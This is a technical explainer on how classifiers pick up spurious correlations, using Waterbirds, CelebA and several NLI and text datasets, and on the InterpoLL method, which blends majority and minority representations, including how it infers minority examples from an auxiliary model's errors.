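# Mixing minority and majority representations in training to counter spurious correlations

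## Spurious correlations, groups and mixup

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature of the input and the label that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Classifiers, which learn from labelled examples how to label new ones, easily pick up such links because a rule that works for most of the training data lowers the training error. The rule then fails on inputs where the link does not hold. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes an image network that recognises monkeys well but may label a monkey holding a guitar as a human, since guitars in its training images tend to appear with humans rather than monkeys.

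The guitar is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in most training examples but is irrelevant to the task. The animal's shape is a core feature, which predicts the label everywhere because it is part of the task. One family of methods tries to weaken shortcuts inside the network. During training, these methods blend the internal representation of a typical example with that of an exception from the same class, so that the shortcut predicts the label less reliably.

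### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so a model can use the background as a shortcut. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) and *ExMap* (2024) list the same number of training images for each combination of bird type and background.

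| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A group is the set of examples with the same label and shortcut value, so Waterbirds has four groups. The shortcut agrees with the label in majority examples but not in minority examples. The training set has 4,555 majority and 240 minority examples.

A model that classifies images by background alone, predicting "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, labels 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%) correctly and the other 240 incorrectly. Its accuracy is 100% on the two groups where the bird matches the background and zero on the two where it doesn't. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so the model's accuracy there is 50%.

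Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, express the pull of a shortcut through Bayes' theorem. They treat an input x as a set of core features c plus an attribute a, here the background, and split the probability of a label y into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, the second is the extra evidence from the attribute, and the last is how common the class is. The second should be 1, because the background should add nothing once the bird is in view. We can roughly estimate its size from the Waterbirds counts if we ignore the core features. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images, but 85% of those with a water background and 1.6% of those with a land background. So a water background multiplies the probability of "waterbird" by about 3.7, and a land background by about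 0.07. A model that fits these proportions needs strong evidence from the bird itself to classify a pelican in a forest as a waterbird.

### Average loss and worst-group accuracy

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the model parameters θ that make the average loss over all n training examples as small as possible. The loss ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the true label. The average can also be written group by group, with n_g for the number of examples in group g:

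L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) = Σ_g (n_g / n) × (average loss in group g)

Each group thus counts in proportion to its size. Landbirds on land make up 73% of the objective and waterbirds on land 1.2%, so a model can misclassify every waterbird on land with little effect on the objective.

An average over test images can hide the same failure, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on. The gap between the two measures is large on Waterbirds because Sagawa and colleagues compute the average by weighting each group's accuracy by the group's share of the *training* set. Under that convention, the background-only model would score 95% on average and 0% on its worst group.

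Real networks fall in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image network, with ERM and reached 97.3% average test accuracy but only 60.0% on the worst group. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, close to what the background alone would give. With longer training, the network fitted every training image in all four groups, including the exceptions, but it still misclassified 40% of new images from its worst group.

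The dataset's validation set, which researchers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training, has the same even split of backgrounds as the test set. This makes any method tuned on it look better than it would in practice. Sagawa and colleagues stress that such a validation set is unusual. A practitioner would normally set aside part of the skewed training data, and would then have only a handful of minority examples to guide those choices.

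### Other datasets

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which the label is hair colour (blond or dark) and the shortcut is gender. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men, and ERM scored 41.1% on its worst group in the same experiments. The shortcut is less strongly associated with the label than in Waterbirds. Yao and colleagues calculated Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, as 0.31 for CelebA and 0.87 for Waterbirds. They class blond men and dark-haired women as the minority groups, although dark-haired women are the largest group in the dataset, with 71,629 images. In this literature, "minority" refers to a mismatch between shortcut and label, and minority groups are usually, though not always, small.

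The remaining datasets consist of text. CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion or a gender. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) give the example that the word "male" is over-represented and "female" under-represented among non-toxic comments.

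MNLI, also known as MultiNLI, is a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) presents its 433,000 sentence pairs. One shortcut is to predict contradiction from negation words such as "never", which Sagawa and colleagues use to define their MNLI groups. Another is to rely on word overlap, since the label is usually entailment when every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support this rule and 261 that contradict it.

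HANS tests whether models rely on word overlap, using 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. Predicting entailment from overlap gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". The four models tested, all trained on MNLI, were almost always right where overlap pointed to the correct answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where it did not. A model that relied on overlap alone would score 50% across all of HANS, so 50% is the baseline for judging results.

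In FEVER, the task is to decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on the claims without any evidence, and it reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The wording of a claim helps predict its label. For example, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims are in claims labelled "refutes". Their symmetric test set pairs every claim with both supporting and refuting evidence, so the claim alone doesn't predict the label. BERT's accuracy was 58.3% on the newly written claim-evidence pairs, down from 86.2% on comparable pairs from the original data.

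QQP (Quora Question Pairs) has about 400,000 pairs of questions, and the task is to decide whether the two questions in a pair mean the same thing. High word overlap again correlates with the answer "yes". *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced a test set of pairs that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". BERT scored above 90% on QQP but 33% on the PAWS pairs drawn from Quora. About 31% of those pairs are true paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would have done almost as well.

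### Mixup and manifold mixup

The remedies that blend examples descend from a general training technique. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed to train a network on weighted averages of pairs of examples in place of the examples themselves. For two examples drawn at random, with inputs xᵢ and xⱼ and labels yᵢ and yⱼ, the new example is

x̃ = (1 − λ) xᵢ + λ xⱼ
ỹ = (1 − λ) yᵢ + λ yⱼ

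The labels are one-hot vectors, with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. A blend of 70% landbird and 30% waterbird therefore has the label (0.7, 0.3). The mixing ratio λ lies between 0 and 1 and comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1 every value is equally likely. As α shrinks towards zero, λ falls closer to 0 or 1 and the procedure approaches ERM. Mixup encourages the network to change its predictions gradually between training examples, and lowered test error on several standard image benchmarks.

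Random pairing does little to counter shortcuts, probably because about 90% of random pairs in Waterbirds join two majority examples. If one is a landbird on land and the other a waterbird on water, the background and the label blend in the same proportion, so the background predicts the new label as well as it did the old ones. Only about 6% of pairs join a majority and a minority example of the same class. When Yao and colleagues tried ordinary mixup on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 56.2%, against 63.7% for ERM (a better-tuned ERM run than the one that gave 60.0%).

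Blending can also take place deeper in the network. A classifier divides into an encoder, which turns the input x into a vector of hidden activations z = f_enc(x), and a classifier head, often a single layer, which turns z into a probability for each class. The vector z is the representation. Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, apply the mixup formula to hidden activations. For each batch of training examples the procedure picks a layer k at random from a permitted set and runs the examples up to that layer. There it blends the activations g_k(x) in pairs:

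g̃ = (1 − λ) g_k(xᵢ) + λ g_k(xⱼ)

The labels blend in the same ratio. The mixed activations then pass through the rest of the network, and the loss updates all the parameters, including those of the layers before the blend. This matters for shortcuts because blending can change what the encoder learns as well as how the head uses it. If the permitted set contains only the input layer, the method is ordinary mixup.

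Images allow either form of mixup, since the average of two photographs is still a grid of pixel values. Sentences cannot be averaged directly because words are discrete (no word lies 30% of the way from "never" to "actor") and two sentences rarely have the same length. An encoder such as BERT turns each sentence into a vector of fixed size, and these vectors can be averaged. Yao and colleagues therefore use manifold mixup on the output of the language model for their text datasets.

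### Rebalancing and same-class blending

Two older remedies change how much each example counts in training without altering the example itself. Reweighting multiplies the loss of some examples. With weights inversely proportional to group size, one waterbird on land would count as much as 62 landbirds on land. Resampling changes how often training draws each example, by repeating rare ones or dropping common ones. How well either works depends on the dataset and on how long training runs.

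Same-class blending alters the training examples by averaging the representations of two examples from the same class, such as a landbird on land (majority) and a landbird on water (minority). Both are landbirds, so the blend keeps the label "landbird" and no label averaging is needed. Suppose, as an idealisation, that one coordinate of the representation encodes the background, with +1 for land and −1 for water. If the minority example gets weight λ and the majority example 1 − λ, that coordinate becomes 1 − 2λ. It falls to 0.4 at λ = 0.3 and to 0 at λ = 0.5, while the features the two birds share keep their full strength. To fit such blends, the network has to rely more on the bird. Real encoders do not keep bird and background in separate coordinates, so how far this happens in practice has to be tested by experiment.

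Korakakis and colleagues built their method, InterpoLL, on this idea. The approach depends heavily on which examples are paired. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that blending only inputs with the same label did not bring the gains of ordinary mixup. But they did not pair inputs by group, and two landbirds picked at random from Waterbirds have different backgrounds only about 10% of the time.

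Deliberately pairing majority examples with minority ones also makes the minority examples appear more often in training. If every majority example in Waterbirds is paired with a random minority example of its own class, each of the 240 minority images enters about 19 blends per pass through the data. Resampling also makes rare images appear more often, but without blending. A rise in worst-group accuracy from deliberate pairing could therefore come from the weakened shortcut, the extra exposure to minority examples, or both.

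## The basic procedure, step by step

InterpoLL, short for InterpoLated Learning, changes ordinary training only by replacing the encoder's representation of each majority example before it reaches the classifier head. The replacement is a weighted average of that representation and the representation of a minority example from the same class, with the minority example weighted at up to one half. Korakakis and colleagues presented the method in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They developed it for text classifiers such as BERT, but nothing in the procedure depends on text.

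### The algorithm

The method needs a labelled training set, a way to split it into majority and minority examples, and a network with an encoder `enc` and a head `head`. One pass through the data looks like this:

```
minority, majority = split(training_set)     # once, before training

for batch in training_set:
    for (x, y) in batch:
        z = enc(x)
        if (x, y) is in majority:
            x_min = random minority example with label y
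            lam   = random number from Uniform(0, 0.5)
            z     = (1 - lam) * z + lam * enc(x_min)
        add loss(head(z), y) to the batch loss
    update enc and head with the gradient of the batch loss
```

An auxiliary model, a small network trained beforehand, is used to split the examples, so nobody has to label the groups by hand. An example counts as minority if the auxiliary model gets its label wrong, and as majority otherwise. The same pattern can occur in either group, depending on the class. In natural language inference, a hypothesis with a negation word is typically a majority example when the label is "contradiction" and a minority example when the label is "entailment".

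Batches come from the whole training set, so they contain majority and minority examples in their usual proportions. The partner for a majority example comes from all the minority examples of its class, not just those in the current batch, because a small batch may have none. With two equally large classes and 5% minority examples, a batch of 32 has no minority example of a given class about 44% of the time. Every partner requires an additional pass through the encoder.

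The procedure draws a new mixing ratio λ for each majority example, uniformly between 0 and 0.5. The majority example therefore always has the larger share of the blend, 75% on average. On the next pass through the data, it is mixed with another partner at another ratio. Manifold mixup instead uses one ratio for a whole batch. Verma and colleagues report that this works as well as one ratio per example, so the choice probably matters little.

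Mixing doesn't change the label, and minority examples go to the classification head unmixed. In the experiments with BERT, the representation is the final-layer vector of the special token at the start of each input. At test time, the network classifies each input without mixing, because choosing an example to mix it with would require knowing its label.

### Reasons for the design

Korakakis and colleagues argue that giving minority examples more weight mostly improves the head and leaves the encoder much as ERM would have trained it. They wanted a method that also changes the representations, which blending inside the network can do.

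The minority partner comes from the same class because the aim is to weaken the shortcut without changing the label. Korakakis and colleagues limit λ to 0.5 to protect accuracy on majority examples, which they want to alter as little as possible so that the network can still fit them. The blend is on average one quarter minority example, which is more than a minimal change, but the majority example keeps the larger share.

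They also describe the method as implicit data augmentation, meaning that it adds variety to the training data without creating new inputs. Repeatedly adding minority representations evens out the overall distribution, which is close to the usual argument for resampling.

### What the description leaves open

A blend depends on the encoder twice, once through the majority example and once through its partner. Korakakis and colleagues write that the backward pass, which computes the gradients, "proceeds as normal" and updates all parameters. They don't say whether gradients also flow through the partner. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the blend z, and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of enc(x) with respect to the encoder's parameters, the encoder's full gradient is

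(1 − λ) J(x_maj)ᵀ g + λ J(x_min)ᵀ g

Standard deep-learning software computes both terms unless the programmer tells it to treat the partner's representation as a constant, which removes the second.

Whether gradients flow through the partner affects how closely the method resembles resampling. If 5% of examples are minority examples, each one enters about 19 blends per pass through the data, with an average weight of 0.25. Counting its one unblended use, its total weight is 1 + 19 × 0.25 = 5.75 times its usual weight. This extra exposure trains both the encoder and the head if gradients flow through the partner. Otherwise, it directly trains only the head, and the encoder gets gradients from each minority example once per pass, as in ordinary training.

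An experiment with manifold mixup suggests that letting gradients reach the encoder helps. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, Verma and colleagues measured a test error of 2.95% when gradients flowed through the whole network, 4.33% when they blocked gradients below the layer where blending happened, and 4.83% without any mixup. But they blocked the gradients of both partners, so the result is only a rough guide to what happens when one partner is held constant.

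The training times in the InterpoLL experiments are weak evidence for the opposite reading. Korakakis and colleagues report four hours for ERM on MNLI and five for InterpoLL. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so encoding a partner for most examples with full gradients should come closer to doubling the training time, whereas a forward pass alone would add about a third at most. However, the times are rounded to whole hours, and an implementation could save time in other ways, such as storing the partners' representations. Someone coding the method could start with both terms, which is the most literal reading of "as normal", and then test the alternative.

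The algorithm also has no instruction for a class without minority examples, where the obvious solution is to leave the majority examples unblended. Korakakis and colleagues don't give the learning rate, batch size or number of training epochs for the main model, so anyone repeating the experiments has to choose them.

### A worked example

Suppose that the representation has just two coordinates, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. In a given class, the shortcut coordinate is +1 in majority examples and −1 in minority examples, and 95% of the examples are majority, as in Waterbirds. (A feature coded as 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent" would behave in the same way after rescaling.) Before blending, the average shortcut coordinate in the class is

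0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90

As with the two landbirds earlier, a blend has the coordinate 1 − 2λ, which comes to 0.5 on average because λ averages 0.25. The minority examples stay at −1, so the class average falls to

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.425

The share of minority material that reaches the head rises from 5% to

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.2875, or 28.75%

Now add a second class of the same size with all signs reversed, so that the label y is +1 or −1 and the shortcut coordinate s equals y in majority examples and −y in minority examples. Both s and y average zero, and y² is always 1. The correlation between them is therefore the average of s × y divided by the square root of the average of s². Before blending this is 0.90 / 1 = 0.90. With blending, 1 − 2λ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its square averages 1/3, and the correlation becomes

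0.425 / √(0.95 × 1/3 + 0.05) ≈ 0.70

The correlation falls by less than the class average because blending also reduces the overall spread of the shortcut coordinate.

Blending reduces the noise in the core coordinate. Suppose this coordinate equals the label plus random noise with variance σ², independent between the two partners. Since both partners have the same label, the blend keeps the label's full contribution, but its noise has variance ((1 − λ)² + λ²)σ². Averaged over λ, this is two thirds of σ². The same factor appears in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data* (Blagus and Lusa, 2013), which studies a method that creates artificial examples of a rare class by blending two of its members. The mixing ratio there runs from 0 to 1, but the average is the same because (1 − λ)² + λ² is symmetric around 0.5.

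This reduction has limits. Blagus and Lusa also show that the artificial examples are strongly correlated with the originals. In Waterbirds, the partners for all 1,057 majority waterbirds would come from the same 56 photographs, so the noise in those photographs would recur in many blends. Test images are unblended, so the noise in their core features is not reduced.

### Why the shortcut weakens but survives

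With λ below 0.5, the shortcut coordinate 1 − 2λ never changes sign, so a classifier that uses only this sign is still right for 95% of the training examples. But mixing shrinks the shortcut's contribution to the margin, the amount by which the score for the correct label exceeds the decision threshold.

The size of the margin matters because the training loss depends on a prediction's confidence as well as its correctness. For example, a head that uses only the shortcut could compute the score 3s. (The best weight for such a head on the unblended data is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9.) Its logistic loss on a majority example of the positive class is ln(1 + e^(−3s)). The table shows this loss for three mixing ratios, and how strongly the gradient pushes up the weight on each coordinate when the core coordinate is 1.

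| Mixing ratio λ | Shortcut coordinate | Loss | Push on shortcut weight | Push on core weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.091 | 0.182 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.554 | 0.043 | 0.426 |

Without blending, a majority example that the shortcut already classifies correctly produces only a small gradient, which is equal for the core and shortcut weights. With blending, the core weight's gradient is twice the shortcut weight's at λ = 0.25 and ten times at λ = 0.45.

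The push on the shortcut weight also rises at λ = 0.25, because the network can make up for a smaller coordinate with a larger weight. The unblended minority examples limit this growth because their coordinate is still at full strength and points the wrong way. Each has a loss of about 3 when the weight is 3 and about 6 when the weight is 6. If the head could use only the shortcut, its best weight would rise from 2.9 to about 3.7 under InterpoLL, but its lowest possible average loss would also rise, from 0.20 to 0.39, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The shortcut is therefore still useful, but the network has more to gain from the core feature than before.

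Simulations in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) give a sense of the size of this effect. The artificial data resemble the worked example, with noisy core and shortcut features centred on +1 or −1. When 90% of examples were from the majority and the core features were much noisier than the shortcut features, large models had a worst-group error of about 55%, even though the training loss weighted each group equally. The best small model had an error of 28.5%. Large models did worse relative to small ones as the majority share grew and as the shortcut became more informative relative to the core feature, measured by the core feature's noise variance divided by the shortcut's.

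Blending improves only the second of these conditions. At a fixed λ, it reduces both noise variances by the same factor but also shrinks the shortcut's signal to 1 − 2λ. When the noise is measured against that smaller signal, the ratio for majority examples is multiplied by (1 − 2λ)², so it falls to a quarter of its original value at λ = 0.25. The share of examples in which the shortcut points to the correct label does not change.

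A network can rely on a strong shortcut even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on inputs with one coordinate that always equalled the label, a shortcut of size 10 that agreed with the label in 90% of training examples, and 298 coordinates of pure noise. The classifier fitted all 1,000 training examples but scored below 40% on a test set where the shortcut agreed with the label in only 10% of examples.

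When a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the usual loss tends towards the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. This favours the shortcut because a shortcut of size 10 gives a majority example that margin with a weight of 0.1, whereas the core coordinate would need a weight of 1. The classifier then fits the minority examples by memorising their noise. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) proves that this kind of solution keeps a large shortcut component when the minority group is small enough.

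It would be natural to conclude that shrinking the shortcut makes this solution unattractive. At λ = 0.45 a shortcut of size 10 shrinks to 1, and the weight it needs is no smaller than that of the core coordinate. But the blend also inherits the partner's noise. If the head is linear with weights w, its score for a blend is the weighted average of its scores for the two partners:

w · z = (1 − λ) w · z_maj + λ w · z_min

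A head that classifies the majority example through the shortcut and the minority example from memory therefore also classifies their blend correctly, without using the core feature. If both examples have a margin of at least 1, so does every blend of them. Since λ can be close to zero, some blends are almost identical to the original majority examples. If the encoder is fixed and a linear head can separate the classes, very long training would thus produce practically the same head with or without InterpoLL.

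The method must therefore take effect before the network has memorised the exceptions, or change what the encoder learns. Korakakis and colleagues' training curves on MNLI and CivilComments are consistent with the first possibility. With ERM, accuracy on minority training examples became high only towards the end of training, while InterpoLL fitted majority and minority examples more evenly throughout.

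They also tested how much of the shortcut remains in the encoder by training probes, which are classifiers that detect a particular feature from the representations alone. On MNLI, the probes detected word overlap with 86.7% accuracy after InterpoLL and 86.9% after ERM, and negation with 94.8% and 95.1%. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. Since the encoder still represents the shortcut almost as clearly as it does after ERM, any gain on minority examples must come from better core features or from a head that gives the shortcut less weight.

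## Finding the minority examples

InterpoLL can weaken a shortcut only if the examples in its minority set contradict that shortcut. Researchers have built such sets in several ways, from labelling the shortcut by hand in every training example to using no group labels.

### Labels and their cost

The most laborious option is to label the group of every training example, for instance by noting the background of each bird photograph. LISA, the mixing method of Yao and colleagues, needs these labels.

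Annotators can do less work by marking only whether each example belongs to the minority. *Just Mix Once* (Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues, 2022) requires only this mark for its method, which blends minority and majority examples of the same class. This saves little work on Waterbirds, where a bird's label and its minority mark together reveal the background. It saves more when the shortcut has many values, such as the different identities that comments can mention.

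The third option is to label groups only in the validation set. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,199 validation images for Waterbirds, about a quarter of the size of its training set, and 19,867 for CelebA, about an eighth. Researchers use these labels to choose settings such as how long to train the auxiliary model, which still has to find the minority examples in the training set without group labels. Another option is to use no group labels at all, and InterpoLL needs none to make its split.

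Giannone and colleagues tried their method at all four levels. The first row of the table shows a variant that also gives extra weight to groups with a high loss.

| Group labels available | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Every training example | 91.3% | 90.0% |
| Minority mark on training examples | 86.1% or 90.5% | 85.6% or 86.1% |
| Validation set only | 88.5% | 84.4% |
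| None | 39.7% to 82.7% | not tested |

The two figures for the minority label come from different ways of sampling the mixing ratio. On Waterbirds, the sampling method affected the result more than replacing the true minority labels with inferred ones.

The last row covers auxiliary models trained for 10 to 100 epochs (passes through the data). When the final model was chosen using validation group labels, worst-group accuracy over the same range of training lengths was 64.2% to 87.5%. Average accuracy was a fair substitute for group labels here, since the run with the best average, at 50 epochs, had a worst-group accuracy of 82.6%. It would probably work less well on a skewed validation set, where majority examples dominate the average.

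### Error sets

Methods without training labels, such as InterpoLL, rely on the mistakes of an auxiliary model. The training examples that this model gets wrong form its error set, which would match the minority exactly if the model used only the shortcut.

A network's errors match the minority examples most closely early in training, because a strong shortcut lowers the average loss before the network has fitted the rarer exceptions. For example, Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 followed the background closely after one pass through Waterbirds but eventually fitted every training image. Such a network has no training errors left, even if it still relies on the background for new images. A short training run stops before the network memorises the exceptions, and a small network lacks the capacity to memorise them.

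Small models did better on the worst group in the simulations described earlier. But an auxiliary model minimises the plain average loss rather than a group-weighted loss, so a small auxiliary model does best by following the shortcut.

Garg and colleagues derive how much of the error set is truly minority in an idealised case with two classes. Let ρ be the share of majority examples, and let ε be the probability that the auxiliary model's prediction departs from what the shortcut suggests. The model then gets a majority example wrong with probability ε and a minority example wrong with probability 1 − ε, so by Bayes' theorem

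P(minority | error) = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, minority examples make up about 72% of the selected set, compared with 5% of the whole training set. Their share falls to 50% at ε = 0.05 and 32% at ε = 0.10, as the auxiliary model follows the shortcut less closely. Majority examples are so numerous that even a low error rate on them adds many to the set by mistake.

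Just Train Twice, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a model briefly and then gives its error set extra weight in a second training run. Just Mix Once builds its error set in the same way, after 40 epochs on Waterbirds, two on MNLI and one on CelebA, but blends the examples instead. For InterpoLL's auxiliary model, Korakakis and colleagues use TinyBERT, a compact version of BERT. (One of their tables calls it BERT-tiny, which is also the name of a different and smaller model, so anyone repeating the work may want to try both.)

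### Measuring similarity instead

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *SelecMix*, avoid a fixed division into majority and minority. Their auxiliary model turns each image i into a vector zᵢ of length 1 and learns to give images with the same label similar vectors. This is a form of contrastive learning. For a pair of images i and k in a batch, the model computes

p_ik = exp(zᵢ · z_k / τ) / Σ_{j≠i} exp(zᵢ · z_j / τ)

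where τ is a constant. Ordinary contrastive training raises log p_ik for every pair with the same label. Hwang and colleagues multiply each pair's term by p_ik raised to a power q, so that pairs with similar vectors count for more. If the network learns the shortcut first, the early similarities reflect the shortcut, and the multiplier reinforces them. In Waterbirds, two landbirds on land would end up close together, and a landbird on water would stay further away.

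For each image in the batch, SelecMix can then pick the image with the same label and the least similar vector. Most images are majority examples, so the one it picks is likely to be a minority example. The method also pairs images with different labels but similar vectors. The auxiliary and main models train at the same time.

On Corrupted CIFAR-10, where each kind of object usually appears with its own type of image distortion, these pairs worked as well as pairs chosen with the true shortcut labels (43.7% accuracy against 43.4%, with 1% minority examples). The evidence from portraits, where the label was age and the shortcut was gender, is less clear. A classifier trained on the auxiliary model's vectors predicted gender with only 59.1% accuracy, yet SelecMix raised accuracy at predicting age from 56.2% to 71.6%, a gain that is hard to explain by accurate pairing alone.

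SelecMix has no threshold to set, but it always picks a partner, even when the batch contains no minority example of the right class. In that case, the least similar image is another majority example.

### How well the split works in InterpoLL

Korakakis and colleagues compared six ways of splitting the data, including one that takes the error set from the main model itself after two epochs of training. For four of the six, they also measured recall, the share of true minority examples that end up in the error set.

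| Source of the error set | Accuracy on HANS | Minority accuracy on CivilComments | Recall on MNLI | Recall on CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 75.6% | 73.9% | 95.1% | 96.8% |
| BERT-base | 75.2% | 73.6% | – | – |
| BERT-large | 74.8% | 73.2% | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| BERT-base, three epochs | 75.1% | 73.8% | 94.6% | 95.9% |
| BERT-base, strong weight decay | 74.9% | 73.7% | 94.1% | 95.9% |
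| Main model, two epochs | 75.3% | 73.5% | – | – |

ERM scored 62.4% on HANS and 63.5% on CivilComments, so the choice of split hardly affected the gain. Recall on FEVER and QQP was similar, and it ranged from 92.7% to 97.1% across the four datasets.

The recall of BERT-large is surprising because it implies that a large network misclassified 93.9% of the minority examples in its training data. The training curves for BERT-base show ERM fitting most of them by the end. Early stopping would explain the figure, but Korakakis and colleagues don't mention using it for BERT-large.

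They also don't explain how they identified the true minority examples. On MNLI, the definition makes a large difference. The 261 pairs that McCoy and colleagues found to contradict the word-overlap rule are about 0.06% of the dataset, and a definition based on negation would give a different set.

### Precision

A high recall is easy to reach with a large error set. An auxiliary model that got every example wrong would have a recall of 100%. Korakakis and colleagues do not report precision, the share of the error set that is truly minority examples.

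Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, of which 500 (5%) are minority examples, and the error set contains 2,000 (20%). If the error set has a recall of 95%, it includes 475 minority examples, so its precision is 475 / 2,000, or about 24%. An error set this large is plausible for MNLI, since even BERT-base trained with ERM misclassifies 15% of ordinary development examples.

The other 1,525 members are majority examples that the auxiliary model found hard, or examples with wrong labels. If a hard majority example serves as the partner, both halves of the blend contain the shortcut, and the shortcut stays at full strength. In the two-coordinate example of the previous section, a perfect split reduced the average shortcut coordinate of a class from 0.90 to 0.425. With the error set above, if all false members have the shortcut at full strength, the average coordinate is 0.525 in the error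 set and 0.994 outside it. The blends then average

0.75 × 0.994 + 0.25 × 0.525 ≈ 0.877

and the class as a whole, including the unblended error set, averages

0.8 × 0.877 + 0.2 × 0.525 ≈ 0.81

Most of the weakening is lost. Each true minority example also enters only about 4 blends per pass through the data, compared with 19 under a perfect split. The real loss may be somewhat smaller, because when an auxiliary model that relies on the shortcut misclassifies majority examples, the shortcut is probably faint in many of them.

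Measurements on Waterbirds suggest that low precision is common. Giannone and colleagues found 107 minority images in an error set of 397 after 20 epochs of auxiliary training, and 110 in an error set of 238 after 60 epochs. Recall was about 45% both times, but precision rose from 27% to 46%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.2% when the final model was chosen without group labels, but only from 84.4% to 87.0% when validation labels guided the choice. This comparison suggests that majority images in the error set do harm, although the two error sets also differ in other ways.

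Recall can also vary between minority groups. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran Just Train Twice on versions of Waterbirds that included a few malicious images. The error set contained about 95% of the waterbirds on land but only 35–39% of the landbirds on water, along with about 5% of the majority images. At those rates, it would contain roughly half of all minority images, and its precision would be about 35% before counting the malicious images. The auxiliary model had apparently learned to recognise many of the 184 landbirds on water, which outnumber the waterbirds on land by more than three to one.

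Given these results, the six nearly identical scores for InterpoLL could have two explanations. All six splits may have found much the same examples, or the method may not be very sensitive to which examples are in the set. In the second case, some of the gain may come from same-class blending in general. A control with randomly chosen error sets of the same size could distinguish between the two explanations, but Korakakis and colleagues don't report one.

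### Recent work on group inference

One way to improve precision is to make the auxiliary model worse at the real task. In *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (PPA), Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) start from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same vector space. They compute the text vectors for the class names, remove those directions from every image vector and train a linear classifier on what remains. This removes much of the information about the bird, so the classifier has to rely more on the background.

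For linear regression, they derive how removing core features changes the weight on the shortcut, s. Let y_o be the contribution of the removed features, and let r_y and r_s be the parts of y_o and s that the remaining features cannot explain. The weight changes by (r_s · r_y) / (r_s · r_s), so it rises whenever r_s and r_y are positively correlated, as one would expect of water and waterbirds.

On Waterbirds, PPA found 80.4% of the worst group with a precision of 44.3%, compared with 78.6% and 24.1% for Just Train Twice. The recall figures match a group of 56 images, the waterbirds on land, so PPA found only one more of them but flagged about 80 fewer other images. The precision figures understate how well both methods find minority examples, because landbirds on water are also minority examples but count as errors.

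Better inference also improved the final classifier. Without the removal step, worst-group accuracy was 81.6% on Waterbirds and 70.0% on CelebA. The removal step raised it to 84.3% and 91.1%, while using the true group labels gave 86.8% and 91.5%. Zhu and colleagues train their final classifier by adjusting for group size rather than by blending, so the benefit for InterpoLL could differ.

Garg and colleagues separate the examples inside the classifier. Their network has an "easy" and a "hard" branch for each class, and it learns to send an image to the hard branch if an earlier stage misclassified it. The hard branches received 82% of landbirds on water and 74% of waterbirds on land, while the easy branches received about 90% of the majority images. If these rates held on the training set, at least a third of the images sent to the hard branches would be minority examples.

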